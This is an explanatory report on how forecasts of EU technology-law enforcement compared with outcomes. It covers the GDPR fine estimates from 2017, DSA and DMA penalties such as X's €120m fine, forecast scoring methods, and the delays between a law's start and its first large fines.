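# How Well Have Predictions of Technology Regulation Enforcement Timelines Held Up?

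## What does it mean to predict when a technology rule will bite?

Technology regulation sets legal conditions on how companies build, sell and run technical products. For instance, it limits what a website may record about its visitors and specifies what evidence the maker of a heart valve must collect before selling it. In the European Union, such laws take effect in steps over several years. Officials announce these steps, law firms and consultancies write client notes about them, and forecasting websites let the public make numerical predictions about them. Most readers of these predictions want to know when companies will start being penalized for breaking the rule.

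A technology rule can be said to bite on the date written in the law, when a regulator first penalises a company, or when companies change what they do. A prediction can be exactly right about the written date and wrong by years about the first penalty, and many predictions don't make clear which of the two they concern. These predictions are easier to check in the EU than in most places, because its laws state dates and its regulators usually announce their large fines.

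### From adoption to payment

An EU regulation is adopted when the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, approve the same text and sign it. It is then published in the EU's Official Journal, and the publication date determines when it enters into force, the day the law legally exists. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is dated 27 April 2016 and was published on 4 May. Its last article set entry into force for the twentieth day after publication, which was 24 May 2016. Companies' obligations under the GDPR began to bind only on the application date, 25 May 2018, two years and a day later.

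Even regulators do not always distinguish the date a law enters into force from the date it begins to apply. In *GDPR*, a blog post of August 2017, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK information commissioner in charge of enforcing data protection, wrote that the regulation "comes into force on 25 May 2018". That is fair enough in everyday English, but in EU law the regulation entered into force in May 2016 and began to apply in May 2018.

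The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, so anyone who warned in 2017 that it would start the following May was right about the obligations. But it did not follow that companies would be fined that month, which had only six days left. Before it can issue a fine, an authority has to learn of a breach of a duty already in force, gather evidence, give the company a chance to answer, and write a decision that can survive in court. The GDPR allows fines only with procedural safeguards and due process.

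The GDPR's obligations and the power to fine took effect together, but other laws set a separate date for enforcement powers. One example is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. Radel-Cormann (2024), in *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*, dates its enactment to October 2022. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms itself, and in April 2023 it named the first nineteen platforms and search engines it would supervise. Their duties began four months after it notified them. The Commission's guide to enforcement under the act, *El marco de aplicación en virtud de la Ley de Servicios Digitales*, dates the power to fine breaches from 17 February 2024. By that date, the companies had a grace period of nearly six months, in which the rules bound them but the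 Commission could not fine them.

One law can also have many application dates. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists application dates from February 2025 to August 2028. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose AI models until a full year after their first duties applied. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), much of the reporting had missed this gap.

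Legal powers have no effect without an authority to use them. In *Enforcing the Digital Services Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Car (2024) described national enforcement of the act as still very limited nine months after its general application date, because member states were late in setting it up. The Commission had opened infringement procedures against several of them. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue more broadly that EU digital enforcement is fragmented, short of resources, and exposed to political pressure when independence matters most. They are advocating reform, and their claim that the gap between the rules and their enforcement is widening is much harder to check than Car's.

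Once an authority is ready, a case usually opens with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. A request is milder than a charge, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a false or incomplete reply. The Commission sent its first requests under the Digital Services Act in October 2023. If it still suspects a violation after reading the answers, it opens formal proceedings. It must then give the company its preliminary findings and hear the response before it adopts a decision, which may include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

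The social network X went through all of these stages. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Its preliminary findings, issued in the summer of 2024, already contained the three complaints of the final decision: a paid blue checkmark that misled users, poor transparency about advertising, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data (Goodwin, 2025). On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. The enforcement lag, measured from 17 February 2024, was between 21 and 22 months.

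Outsiders could follow this process only through public announcements. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms (2025)*, which uses the X investigation as its case study, calls the process substantially opaque because so few of the legal documents are public. A forecaster can see that a case has moved from requests to proceedings, but not why it moved or how strong the evidence is.

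A fine may not be final, because the company can appeal GDPR decisions to national courts and Commission decisions to the EU's General Court. X, X.AI Holdings and Musk each brought a case in the General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the appeal was still open that September, when the US Justice Department applied to join it on X's side.

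A company that appeals a fine must still either pay it or lodge a financial guarantee. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) cites a Commission spokesman who confirmed in March that X had paid. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA showed teeth against X* reports that the Commission, when asked how X had settled the bill, said it does not discuss such transactions, so a guarantee remains possible. X also proposed changes to its checkmarks around the same time, more than two and a half years after its duties under the act began.

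### What the laws require

Besides the platform laws, four sets of rules supply most of the evidence on enforcement dates.

The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles information about identifiable people in the EU. Those it covers need a lawful ground, such as consent that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and may collect only what the purpose requires. Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that investigates and fines.

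The cookie rules are older and narrower. A 2002 directive, since amended, requires websites to get a visitor's consent before storing or reading files on the visitor's device, unless the service cannot work without them. The usual targets are advertising trackers. Because this is a directive, not a regulation, each country writes its own version and chooses its own enforcer, but the definition of consent now comes from the GDPR.

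The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, covers products from contact lenses to pacemakers. Manufacturers must show clinical evidence that a device is safe and works, and all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a state authorises to certify products. National authorities police the market, but the strongest sanction is automatic, because a device without a required certificate cannot lawfully go on sale. The date of the first fine would therefore be a poor measure of when this law began to bite.

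The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a larger number of high-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications. Makers of high-risk systems face heavier duties. General-purpose models have their own rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office supervises these models, national authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

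### Who predicts, and what they stand to gain

The statutory timetable, meaning the dates in the law itself, works as a forecast, though it is rarely thought of as one. When legislators set 2 August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties in the AI Act, they were in effect predicting that technical standards and national authorities would be ready by then. They were not ready, and with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) the same legislators moved the date for sensitive uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, blaming those delays. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it replaced. Lawmakers risk little by such optimism, since an early date makes them look resolute on the day of the vote and a later parliament can change it.

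Regulators' statements are unusual predictions because the speaker partly controls the outcome. Pinsent Masons' *UK watchdog seeks to quell fears about heavy fines under the GDPR* reports that Denham promised in 2017 not to make an example of businesses for minor infringements soon after the GDPR took effect, and dismissed such fears as "scaremongering". *ICO*, in the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business, reports that she also said warnings and reprimands would hurt a company's reputation even if they cost it no money. A regulator wants companies nervous enough to prepare and relaxed enough to talk, and it can send both signals at once. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* assures model developers that in one important way "nothing changes in August", when its powers begin, but also mentions fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and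 the power to have a model taken off the market.

Consultancies, law firms and software vendors sell help with compliance, and alarming estimates help them sell more. *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, complained at the time of misinformation and scaremongering, some of which "seems commercially driven". The ICO was defending its own reputation, so its word alone would not settle the point. Better evidence comes from the DMA, a trade body for marketers. Its *What the Information Commissioner (didn’t) do when she was on her holidays* concedes that commentators had overplayed the maximum fines, but that quoting the maximum is probably still the most reliable way to make senior executives pay attention. Not every adviser is alarmist. Simmons & Simmons told its readers to expect the AI Act's penalties later than the reports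 suggested.

Crowd forecasting websites combine many people's estimates. Forecasters earn points for accuracy on Metaculus and win or lose money on Polymarket, so they are the only predictors covered here whose reward depends directly on being right. However, their questions need clear answers, which favours "will the date move?" over "will companies feel any pressure?" Forecasters also have little reason to keep their estimates up to date when a question won't resolve for three years.

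### How to score a prediction

The natural score for a predicted date is the signed error in months. If someone had predicted that the first fine under the Digital Services Act would come on the day the power to fine began, the error would be about +21.6 months, because the fine came that much later. Errors of +10 and −10 average to zero, which hides how far off both forecasts were. It is therefore best to report the average signed error, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, alongside the average size of the error. For an event that has not happened yet, only a minimum error is known. The error on the AI Act's original high-risk date is already at least 16 months, and the final figure will not be known until the duties apply. Leaving such cases out would make forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the longest delays are the ones still running.

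Probability forecasts need a different measure, usually the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of a fine by the end of the year scores 0.7² = 0.49 if there is no fine and 0.3² = 0.09 if there is one. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

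Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so shading the number up to sound bold or down to sound safe makes the expected score worse. One miss proves little, because a forecaster who rightly says 70% will still be on the wrong side three times in ten and will average 0.21 over a long run. Telling a skilled forecaster from a lucky one therefore takes many forecasts.

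Neither tool can handle the phrase "up to". The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious group of breaches. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €2 billion, which is consistent with a fine of €1.9 billion, a fine of €1 million or no fine at all. Every company with a turnover below €500 million has the same €20 million limit, so a small firm can learn almost nothing from it about its likely fine. Authorities must weigh eleven factors, including intent, earlier breaches and cooperation, before they set the amount. People still quote the legal maximum as if it were an estimate.

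It is harder to tell when a conditional prediction has failed. "If you ignore the rules, you will be fined within a year" can be tested only in cases where somebody ignored the rules, and someone has to judge which cases those are. Denham's promise about minor infringements is hard to test because it doesn't say where minor ends and serious begins, or how long "shortly after" the start lasts. If a fine came early, a defender of the promise could always reply that the breach had been serious. A warning can also lead the companies most likely to be fined to comply, which removes the cases that would have tested it.

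A forecast can be scored if it states an amount, a deadline and a probability, such as a 30% chance that some EU authority fines a single company more than €100 million under the GDPR before 25 May 2019. That forecast scores 0.49 if such a fine comes in time and 0.09 if it does not.

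## How did the predictions of GDPR fines compare with the fines?

In the spring and summer of 2017, about a year before the GDPR began to apply, consultancies and security companies published totals for the fines they expected. Three of them explained their calculations in enough detail to reproduce, so readers can check which of their numbers were wrong as well as how far off the totals were. Consult Hyperion estimated the fines on European banks. Oliver Wyman estimated those on the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. NCC Group took fines that the UK regulator, the ICO, had already imposed under the older law and recalculated them under the GDPR.

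### Three sums from 2017

Consult Hyperion's *GDPR: Banks, Breaches and Billion Euro Fines* (2017) is the most detailed of the three. AllClear ID, a company that sold help to businesses after a data breach, paid for it. Consult Hyperion forecast that European banks could face about €4,662 million in fines in the GDPR's first three years, and called that figure conservative.

The forecast counted 27 known breaches over ten years at the 32 EU banks that rank among the world's 100 largest by assets. Over 320 bank-years, that is a little over 8% a year for each bank, or 2.56 breaches a year across the group (32 × 0.08). The forecast put the fine for each breach at €260m, which is 2% of the yearly revenue of the median bank in the group and implies revenue of €13bn. For the next 75 banks, it assumed the same 8% rate, or six breaches a year, and a fine of €48m per breach, which is 2% of their smaller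 median revenue.

For some 5,000 small banks, it started from an estimate of 514 verified breaches a year in the financial sector worldwide. It assigned a quarter of these to the EU, because the EU has about a quarter of the world's banks, and subtracted the breaches it had already assigned to the larger banks. That left about 120 breaches a year, at a flat €5m each.

| Group | Banks | Breaches a year | Fine per breach | Fines a year |
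|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 2.56 | €260m | €666m |
| Medium | 75 | 6 | €48m | €288m |
| Small | about 5,000 | 120 | €5m | €600m |
| All | about 5,100 | about 129 | €12.1m on average | €1,554m |

The forecast for three such years totals €4,662m. One sentence in the paper describes the same breaches as a three-year total, which would cut the forecast to a third, but the table and the appendix both give them as a yearly figure.

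The calculation leaves out the chance that an authority investigates, finds a violation and decides to fine, which amounts to setting that chance at 100%. But a breach is not in itself a violation of the GDPR. The law requires security appropriate to the risk, so a bank that had such security can lose data to a skilled thief without owing a fine.

Consult Hyperion also wrongly described 2% as the penalty for a first offence, with 4% for repeat offenders. In the regulation, 2% is the maximum for one group of duties, which includes security and breach notification, and 4% is the maximum for another group. So the forecast sets every fine on the larger banks at a legal maximum. It was conservative in using 2% instead of 4%, and in its number of breaches, since banks probably under-reported them. Consult Hyperion did acknowledge in its appendix that authorities keep "considerable discretion" over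 the penalty, and it told banks that good preparation would lower the bill.

The Register's *Banks could be stung for €5bn under GDPR* immediately treated the paper as a sales pitch and pointed out that the paper's headline figure was one year's scenario multiplied by three.

Oliver Wyman, a management consultancy, had published its estimate a month earlier, in *FTSE 100 Companies Could Face Up to £5 Billion a Year* (2017). It selected the FTSE 100 companies that deal with many customers and had a known data breach in the previous five years, then applied the 4% maximum to one year's turnover for each. This came to £25bn, which implies a combined turnover of around £625bn. Oliver Wyman then spread the £25bn over five years.

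The £5bn is a maximum, added up over every company that had suffered a breach, so actual fines could be lower. The first sentence of the press release included the condition "if they don't comply", but the headline predicted a "GDPR tsunami" without that condition.

NCC Group, a British security company, estimated what the ICO's past fines would have been under GDPR's maximums. The old maximum was £500,000. According to Tech Monitor, NCC Group estimated that the £880,500 of fines from 2016 would have been £69m, 79 times as much, and the £1m from 2015 would have been £35m.

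NCC Group's published examples fit a simple rule of applying each fine's percentage of the old maximum to the new maximum. TalkTalk, a telecoms company, had paid £400,000, or 80% of the old maximum, over a hack that exposed about 160,000 customers' data. NCC Group's equivalent was £59m, which is 80% of about £74m, or 4% of a turnover of £1.8bn. The online pharmacy Pharmacy2U had paid £130,000, or 26% of the old maximum, for selling customer information. The equivalent was £4.4m, which is 26% of £17m, or roughly €20m at the time.

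TalkTalk accounts for £59m of the £69m. The other 2016 fines rise about 21-fold, compared with 79-fold when TalkTalk is included, because the maximum for small firms is a fixed €10m or €20m, depending on the breach, rather than a percentage of turnover.

NCC Group estimated what the ICO's 2016 fines would have been under GDPR. The estimate could serve as a forecast only if the ICO kept fining at the same share of a much higher limit. Decision Marketing's *ICO's 2016 fines would rocket to £69m under GDPR* explained in the text that the model estimated a likely maximum, but its headline and opening presented the £69m as what companies would have paid, adding to the "doom and gloom" about the coming law.

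### What the authorities imposed

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published the first official count in *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR*. It covered nine months and reported €55,955,871 in fines from eleven countries. The authorities had handled 206,326 cases by then, 64,684 of which began with a company reporting a data breach.

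Almost all of the money came from one fine, the €50m that the French authority imposed on Google in January 2019 for telling users too little about how it used their data and for relying on invalid consent to personalised advertising. All the other fines in Europe came to about €6m. The Google case didn't involve stolen data, so it wasn't the kind of event that Consult Hyperion or Oliver Wyman had modelled. The Register's *Year 1 of GDPR* (2019) noted that the authorities said they were just getting started, and that the French authority called 2019 a year of transition.

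GDPR fines had reached €114m by January 2020, about 20 months after the law took effect, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper reported in ITPro's *Data protection fines hit £100m during first 18 months of GDPR*. France imposed €51.1m of this, nearly all of it on Google, and Germany imposed more than €24m. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, had fined nobody under the GDPR. DLA Piper counted €158.5m in fines over the following twelve months, according to Verdict's *GDPR fines increase*.

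The later totals are much larger:

| Up to | Total fines since May 2018 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | €56m | EDPB |
| January 2020 | €114m | DLA Piper, in ITPro |
| March 2021 | €262m | CMS |
| March 2022 | €1.58bn | CMS |
| Autumn 2023 | €4.2bn | European Commission |
| January 2025 | €5.88bn | DLA Piper |
| January 2026 | €7.1bn | DLA Piper |

The law firm CMS, which keeps a public database of fines, published the 2021 and 2022 figures in *New Europe-wide analysis shows GDPR fines are here to stay* and *GDPR fines exceed EUR 1.5 billion in Europe*. Most of the increase between them came from two fines, €746m against Amazon in Luxembourg and €225m in Ireland. The 2023 figure is from the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), and the last two are from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025)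 and its 2026 edition.

These counts differ because some authorities keep fines confidential and courts cancel others, but nothing below depends on which total is right. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) gives €6.11bn for March 2026, about €1bn less than DLA Piper had counted two months earlier. The Amazon fine probably explains most of the gap. DLA Piper still includes it because a Luxembourg court upheld it in March 2025, but it is missing from the ten largest fines in Enforcement Tracker's *GDPR Fines*, the online version of CMS's database.

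The three years covered by Consult Hyperion's forecast ended in May 2021. By 1 March 2021, CMS had counted €261.7m in fines across all sectors. Even if banks had paid all of it, the forecast would have been nearly 18 times too high.

Banks paid far less than forecast. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Finance, Insurance and Consulting* (2026) puts the whole sector's fines at about €88m in nearly eight years. That total includes insurers, consultants and credit agencies, as well as five years outside the forecast, so it is a generous upper limit on what banks paid in the first three years. Two Spanish decisions from around the start of 2021, also listed in the online decision register *EU Regulation 2016/679*, set a lower limit of €11m, with fines of €6m against CaixaBank and €5m against BBVA.

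The fines therefore totalled between €11m and €88m. Consult Hyperion's forecast of €4,662m was about 50 to 400 times too high. Confidential fines would have to total billions of euros for the forecast to be accurate.

### Breaches, chance and size

A forecast of fines for data breaches is a product of three numbers:

total fines = breaches × chance that a breach leads to a fine × average fine

Consult Hyperion based its total on about 129 breaches a year, a 100% chance of a fine for each breach, and an average fine of €12.1m. At least one of these figures was too high and at least one was too low.

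Consult Hyperion's predicted number of breaches was, if anything, too low. It correctly predicted that compulsory reporting would uncover many breaches that companies had kept to themselves. In the UK, breach reports rose from 3,311 to about 14,072 in the year the GDPR began to apply, according to Silicon UK's *UK Data Breach Reports Up Four Times Under GDPR*. Across Europe, DLA Piper's figures add up to around 281,000 notifications by January 2021.

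The chance of a fine was very small. CMS had found 526 fines by March 2021, or about one for every 530 breach notifications (0.19%). This ratio is rough, because it includes many fines that had nothing to do with breaches and leaves out fines that were never made public. The authorities had reported over 6,680 fines to the European Commission by autumn 2023. Companies had sent an estimated 580,000 notifications by then, based on DLA Piper's totals, so even this fuller count gives a little over 1%.

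Few reported breaches in the UK led to fines either. A&L Goodbody's *Largest ever GDPR fines announced by ICO* cites the ICO's annual report for 2018–19. The regulator took no further action in 82% of the breach cases it closed that year and told the organisation to do more in 17%. The remaining cases, fewer than 1%, led to audits and improvement plans as well as penalties. DAC Beachcroft's *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf* counts two fines, one still provisional at the time, from more than 3,500 UK reports of ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment) since the GDPR began to apply.

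Authorities choose which cases to fine. The EDPB (2023) reported that they have typically fined organisations that handled many people's data, mishandled health data, broke several provisions at once, or ignored an earlier order. In many other cases they issued a reprimand or an order to comply. In some countries, authorities couldn't impose administrative fines. Danish law lets only the courts impose them, and Slovenia didn't pass the legislation its authority needed until 2023.

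The size of the fines can be checked against the financial sector directly, using CMS's figures up to March 2026:

| Per year | Consult Hyperion's forecast | Finance, insurance and consulting, 2018–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All fines | 129 | about 40 |
| Fines for poor security | 129 | about 12 |
| Average fine | €12.1m | about €0.29m |
| Total | €1,554m | about €11m |

Consult Hyperion's forecast of total yearly fines was nearly 140 times too high. It overestimated the number of fines by a factor of about three and their size by a factor of about forty. Although the forecast left out the chance that a breach leads to a fine, the error in number was not larger because authorities also fined financial firms for many things other than breaches. Only 91 of the sector's 307 fines were mainly for weak security, and counting those alone, the predicted number was about eleven times too high.

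The largest fine in the sector, €6m against CaixaBank, was mainly about consent. The bank made customers accept a policy that let it share their data throughout its group, with no way to refuse the sharing. Complaints and inspections can lead to such cases without a breach, so a model that starts from breaches misses them.

The closest match to what Consult Hyperion had in mind came in December 2024. Intruders had used a broker's login to get into a Spanish bank's customer system, affecting about 1.5 million people. The Spanish authority found that the bank had neither adequate security nor a risk assessment. It set the fine at €5m and cut it to €4m because the bank paid at once. Consult Hyperion had used €5m as the average for a *small* bank. It had also called the duty to report a breach within 72 hours the "highest risk item" in the law. According to DLA Piper, the Polish authority fined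 a bank €870,000 for a closely related failure, not telling customers about a breach.

### British Airways and Marriott

For fifteen months, the 2017 estimates seemed to have come true in the UK. In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.39m and the hotel group Marriott £99.2m over data breaches. Attackers had diverted visitors from the British Airways website to a fraudulent one and collected details, including payment card data, of about 500,000 customers. The Marriott breach exposed around 339 million guest records, about 30 million of them belonging to people in the EU. It began in 2014 at Starwood, a rival chain that Marriott bought in 2016 without detecting the breach.

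British Airways' proposed fine was 1.5% of its worldwide turnover, close to the 2% that Consult Hyperion had assumed. ITPro left the two proposed penalties out of its £97m total for GDPR fines in Europe up to January 2020 because the ICO had not finalised them, but noted that they could raise the total to £379m.

Information Age's *What has been the ICO's approach to fines since GDPR implementation?* wrongly described both as penalties the ICO had "successfully levied", when the ICO had only issued notices of intent. According to Clifford Chance's *ICO announces significantly reduced GDPR fine for British Airways* (2020), the ICO must announce its intention to fine a company and hear its arguments about whether it should pay and how much. The ICO then has six months to issue the penalty. For British Airways that deadline was January 2020, but the final notice came in October 2020.

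The final fines were €22.0m for British Airways and €20.4m for Marriott, according to the register *EU Regulation 2016/679*. British Airways paid about a tenth of the announced amount and Marriott less than a fifth. The airline's fine fell from 1.5% of turnover to roughly 0.16%.

British Airways is a useful test of the 2017 methods because the breach was serious, it had many victims, and the regulator was at first prepared to impose a very large fine. Consult Hyperion's 2% would have given a fine of about £245m and Oliver Wyman's 4% about £490m. The actual fine was around £20m. Even in this case, where an authority did fine a large company for a breach, the two methods gave figures about 12 and 24 times too high.

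The date on which a prediction is checked also matters. Anyone who checked the 2017 predictions against newspaper headlines in the summer of 2019 would have concluded that the authorities were starting to fine at close to the predicted rates. A forecast about fines should specify whether a notice of intent counts, and it should be judged correct only after the final decision and any appeals, which can take years more.

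### Were the forecasters only early?

The best defence of the 2017 estimates is that fines did reach the predicted scale, only later than predicted. Total GDPR fines passed €4.66bn at some point between autumn 2023 and January 2025. If Consult Hyperion had been forecasting all GDPR fines, the total would have arrived between two and a half and nearly four years late, which is a large error but a common one. The largest cases against technology companies took that long partly because authorities in several countries had to agree on them.

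Consult Hyperion was forecasting fines on banks for data breaches, but the billions came from other companies for other reasons. The ten largest fines in DLA Piper's 2026 survey, nine of them against big technology companies, add up to €4.57bn, nearly two thirds of its total. Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead* puts the total for media, telecommunications and broadcasting at €4.97bn. The financial sector's €88m is about 1.4% of the total value of fines in CMS's database.

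The offences were different too. The record €1.2bn fine on Meta, the owner of Facebook, was for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. TikTok's €530m fine was for letting staff in China access European users' data, and Uber's €290m fine was also for transfers abroad. Only two of the ten, both against Meta, were for leaks of users' data: €265m after outsiders harvested Facebook users' details, and €251m for a 2018 breach. So a breach can lead to a nine-figure fine, but only at a company with billions of users and a very large turnover.

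Fines on financial firms are rising. The sector's total grew by €20.7m in CMS's latest year, nearly a quarter of all its fines since 2018. At that pace, the total would take more than 200 years to reach €4,662m.

Oliver Wyman's figure still looks far too high when later fines are counted. DLA Piper could find £6.2bn in fines on all companies in 31 countries over more than seven and a half years, which is a little more than Oliver Wyman's figure for some of the FTSE 100 in one year. The ICO's own GDPR fines total €90.3m, or about £79m, and British Airways and Marriott account for nearly half of that. The UK total understates what FTSE 100 companies paid, because they also face authorities elsewhere in Europe, but a careful count seems unlikely to come anywhere near £5bn a year.

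NCC Group's hypothetical recalculation of past fines came closest, although it was not meant as a forecast. The recalculated fines averaged £52m a year for 2015 and 2016, about five times the roughly £10m a year that the ICO has actually imposed under the GDPR. The other two estimates were much further off. NCC Group started from real penalties, so its total already reflected the ICO's practice of not fining most companies, but the company wrongly assumed that fines would grow in proportion to the maximum. Two years later, in *Don't be driven by the fines of others* (2019), it noted that the new law had not brought a record number of ICO penalties.

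The ICO's caution has also been a matter of policy, which calculations from breach numbers could not have predicted. The odds of a fine depend heavily on who runs the authority, and commissioners change more often than laws. John Edwards, who succeeded Denham as information commissioner, said in November 2024 that he did not think the size or number of fines was a good measure of impact. According to DLA Piper, he argued that large fines would tie up his office in litigation for years. Even so, the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14m in October 2025 over a breach in which hackers stole millions of people's information.

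Advisers who predicted the direction of fines did better than those who predicted totals. In January 2020 a DLA Piper partner told ITPro to expect more multi-million-euro fines over the coming year, and fines over the next twelve months totalled 39% more than in the previous twenty. On 28 May 2019 the law firm RPC said in *Average ICO fine jumps 14% in a year to £143,000* that the ICO was only "scratching the surface of its powers" and told readers not to expect blockbuster fines yet. The British Airways announcement six weeks later seemed to prove RPC wrong, but at the start of 2020 the ICO's GDPR fines still totalled just €320,000, and the airline's final penalty came nine months after that.

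DLA Piper reviews its own forecasts each year, which few advisers do. All five of its predictions for 2025 were that something would continue, such as close attention to transparency or the ICO's light touch. It judged that they had largely held, except for the ICO's fines over poor security. Predictions like these are easier to get right, but they tell a company less. None of the five gave an amount or a probability, so a finance director could not have used them to decide how much money to set aside for a fine.

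## How long does it take from the start of a law to its first large penalty?

Consult Hyperion's forecast covered the GDPR's first three years, which ended in May 2021. By then, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the big technology companies, had not fined anyone more than €450,000. Its first large fine came three months later, and most came well after that. By April 2026 its fines totalled just over €4bn, according to *Fines*, its own list of decisions.

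The enforcement lag is the time from the day a company must comply with a law, or the day the regulator gains the power to fine if that is later, to the first penalty. One fast case can make enforcement of a whole law look quick, so the table below also gives the time from the same starting day to later fines.

This section covers the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA limits how the very largest platforms may treat the businesses and customers who depend on them. For example, a search engine covered by the DMA may not favour its owner's other services. The section measures the time from 25 May 2018 for the GDPR, 25 August 2023 for the DSA and 7 March 2024 for the DMA. The DSA date is when duties began for the first platforms under the Commission's supervision.

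| Law | Company | Fine | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, France | Google | €50m | January 2019 | about 8 |
| GDPR, Ireland | WhatsApp | €225m | 20 August 2021 | 38.8 |
| GDPR, Ireland | Facebook and Instagram | €390m | 31 December 2022 | 55.2 |
| GDPR, Ireland | WhatsApp | €5.5m | 12 January 2023 | 55.6 |
| GDPR, Ireland | Meta (data transfers) | €1.2bn | 12 May 2023 | 59.6 |
| GDPR, Ireland | Google | €403m | September 2026 | about 100 |
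| DMA | Apple and Meta | €500m and €200m | 23 April 2025 | 13.5 |
| DMA | Google | €890m | 23 July 2026 | 28.5 |
| DSA | X | €120m | 5 December 2025 | 27.3 |
| DSA | AliExpress | €550m | 20 July 2026 | 34.8 |
| DSA | Temu | €200m | by October 2026 | under 39 |
| DSA | Meta | none yet | | over 39 |

The choice of starting day matters most for the DSA. The Commission could fine X as soon as X's duties began, because under Article 93 of the act its powers over the largest platforms, including fines, had applied since 16 November 2022. The Commission's guide to enforcement instead dates the power to fine from 17 February 2024, when the act began to apply to online services in general. Counting from that day would make X's lag 21.6 months.

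The later GDPR figures are a weaker measure of a regulator's speed, because some of those investigations began long after May 2018. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces the Irish fine on Google to complaints made as far back as 2018. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) describes a six-year investigation of Google's location tracking, so roughly two of the eight years from 2018 to the fine passed before the investigation opened.

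### The complaints of 25 May 2018

Max Schrems is an Austrian lawyer whose group, noyb, brings privacy complaints on behalf of users. On the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints for an Austrian, a Belgian and a German user about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which all belong to the company now called Meta.

The GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Meta had relied on users' consent, but just before the law began to apply, it rewrote its terms of service and switched to claiming that most of its processing was necessary to perform its contract with users. It argued that personalised advertising was part of the service the contract promised. Users who refused to click "I accept" lost access to the service, which noyb called forced consent.

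A user can complain to any national authority, but when a company operates across borders, one lead authority handles the case, usually that of the country where the company has its main EU office. Meta's lead authority is in Ireland. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision, which it must send to the other authorities whose residents the case affects. If they object and the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, and its ruling binds the lead authority. The lead authority can issue the final decision only after these steps.

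The Facebook and Instagram complaints went through every step. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the Irish authority concluded in its drafts that Meta had broken the GDPR's transparency rules by not telling users clearly which legal ground it relied on, but that the contract ground itself was acceptable in principle. The other authorities agreed about transparency and wanted larger fines. Ten of the 47 raised further objections, chiefly to the contract ground, because they did not think a social network needed personalised advertising to deliver what it had promised its users. More authorities may have disagreed, because, as noyb pointed out in *Meta Advertising Ban* (2023), they tend not to object formally when others have already raised the point.

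The Board ruled on 5 December 2022. It rejected many of the objections but agreed that a contract could not justify behavioural advertising, and it told the Irish authority to raise the fines. The authority had proposed between €28m and €36m, according to noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023). The final decisions came 26 days after the ruling, with fines of €210m for Facebook and €180m for Instagram. The WhatsApp complaint ended two weeks later with a fine of €5.5m.

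Some cases have taken longer than the four years and seven months needed to settle whether a company can call its advertising a contract. Another person complained in 2018 that Facebook would not give him the data it held on him in an internal warehouse called Hive. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Irish authority still had only a preliminary draft decision, with fines of up to €430m, and that Meta had just lost a High Court challenge to it.

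### Where the months went

Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*, a law firm's client note, lists delay among the main criticisms of the lead-authority system. In the case with the clearest dates, the €225m WhatsApp fine, disputes between authorities took up a minority of the time. The fine came from a separate investigation that the Irish authority opened itself. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the investigation opened in December 2018, the Irish authority sent its draft to the other authorities in December 2020, and the final decision came in August 2021. The Irish authority therefore spent two years on its own work, and the objections, the Board's ruling and the redrafting took another eight months.

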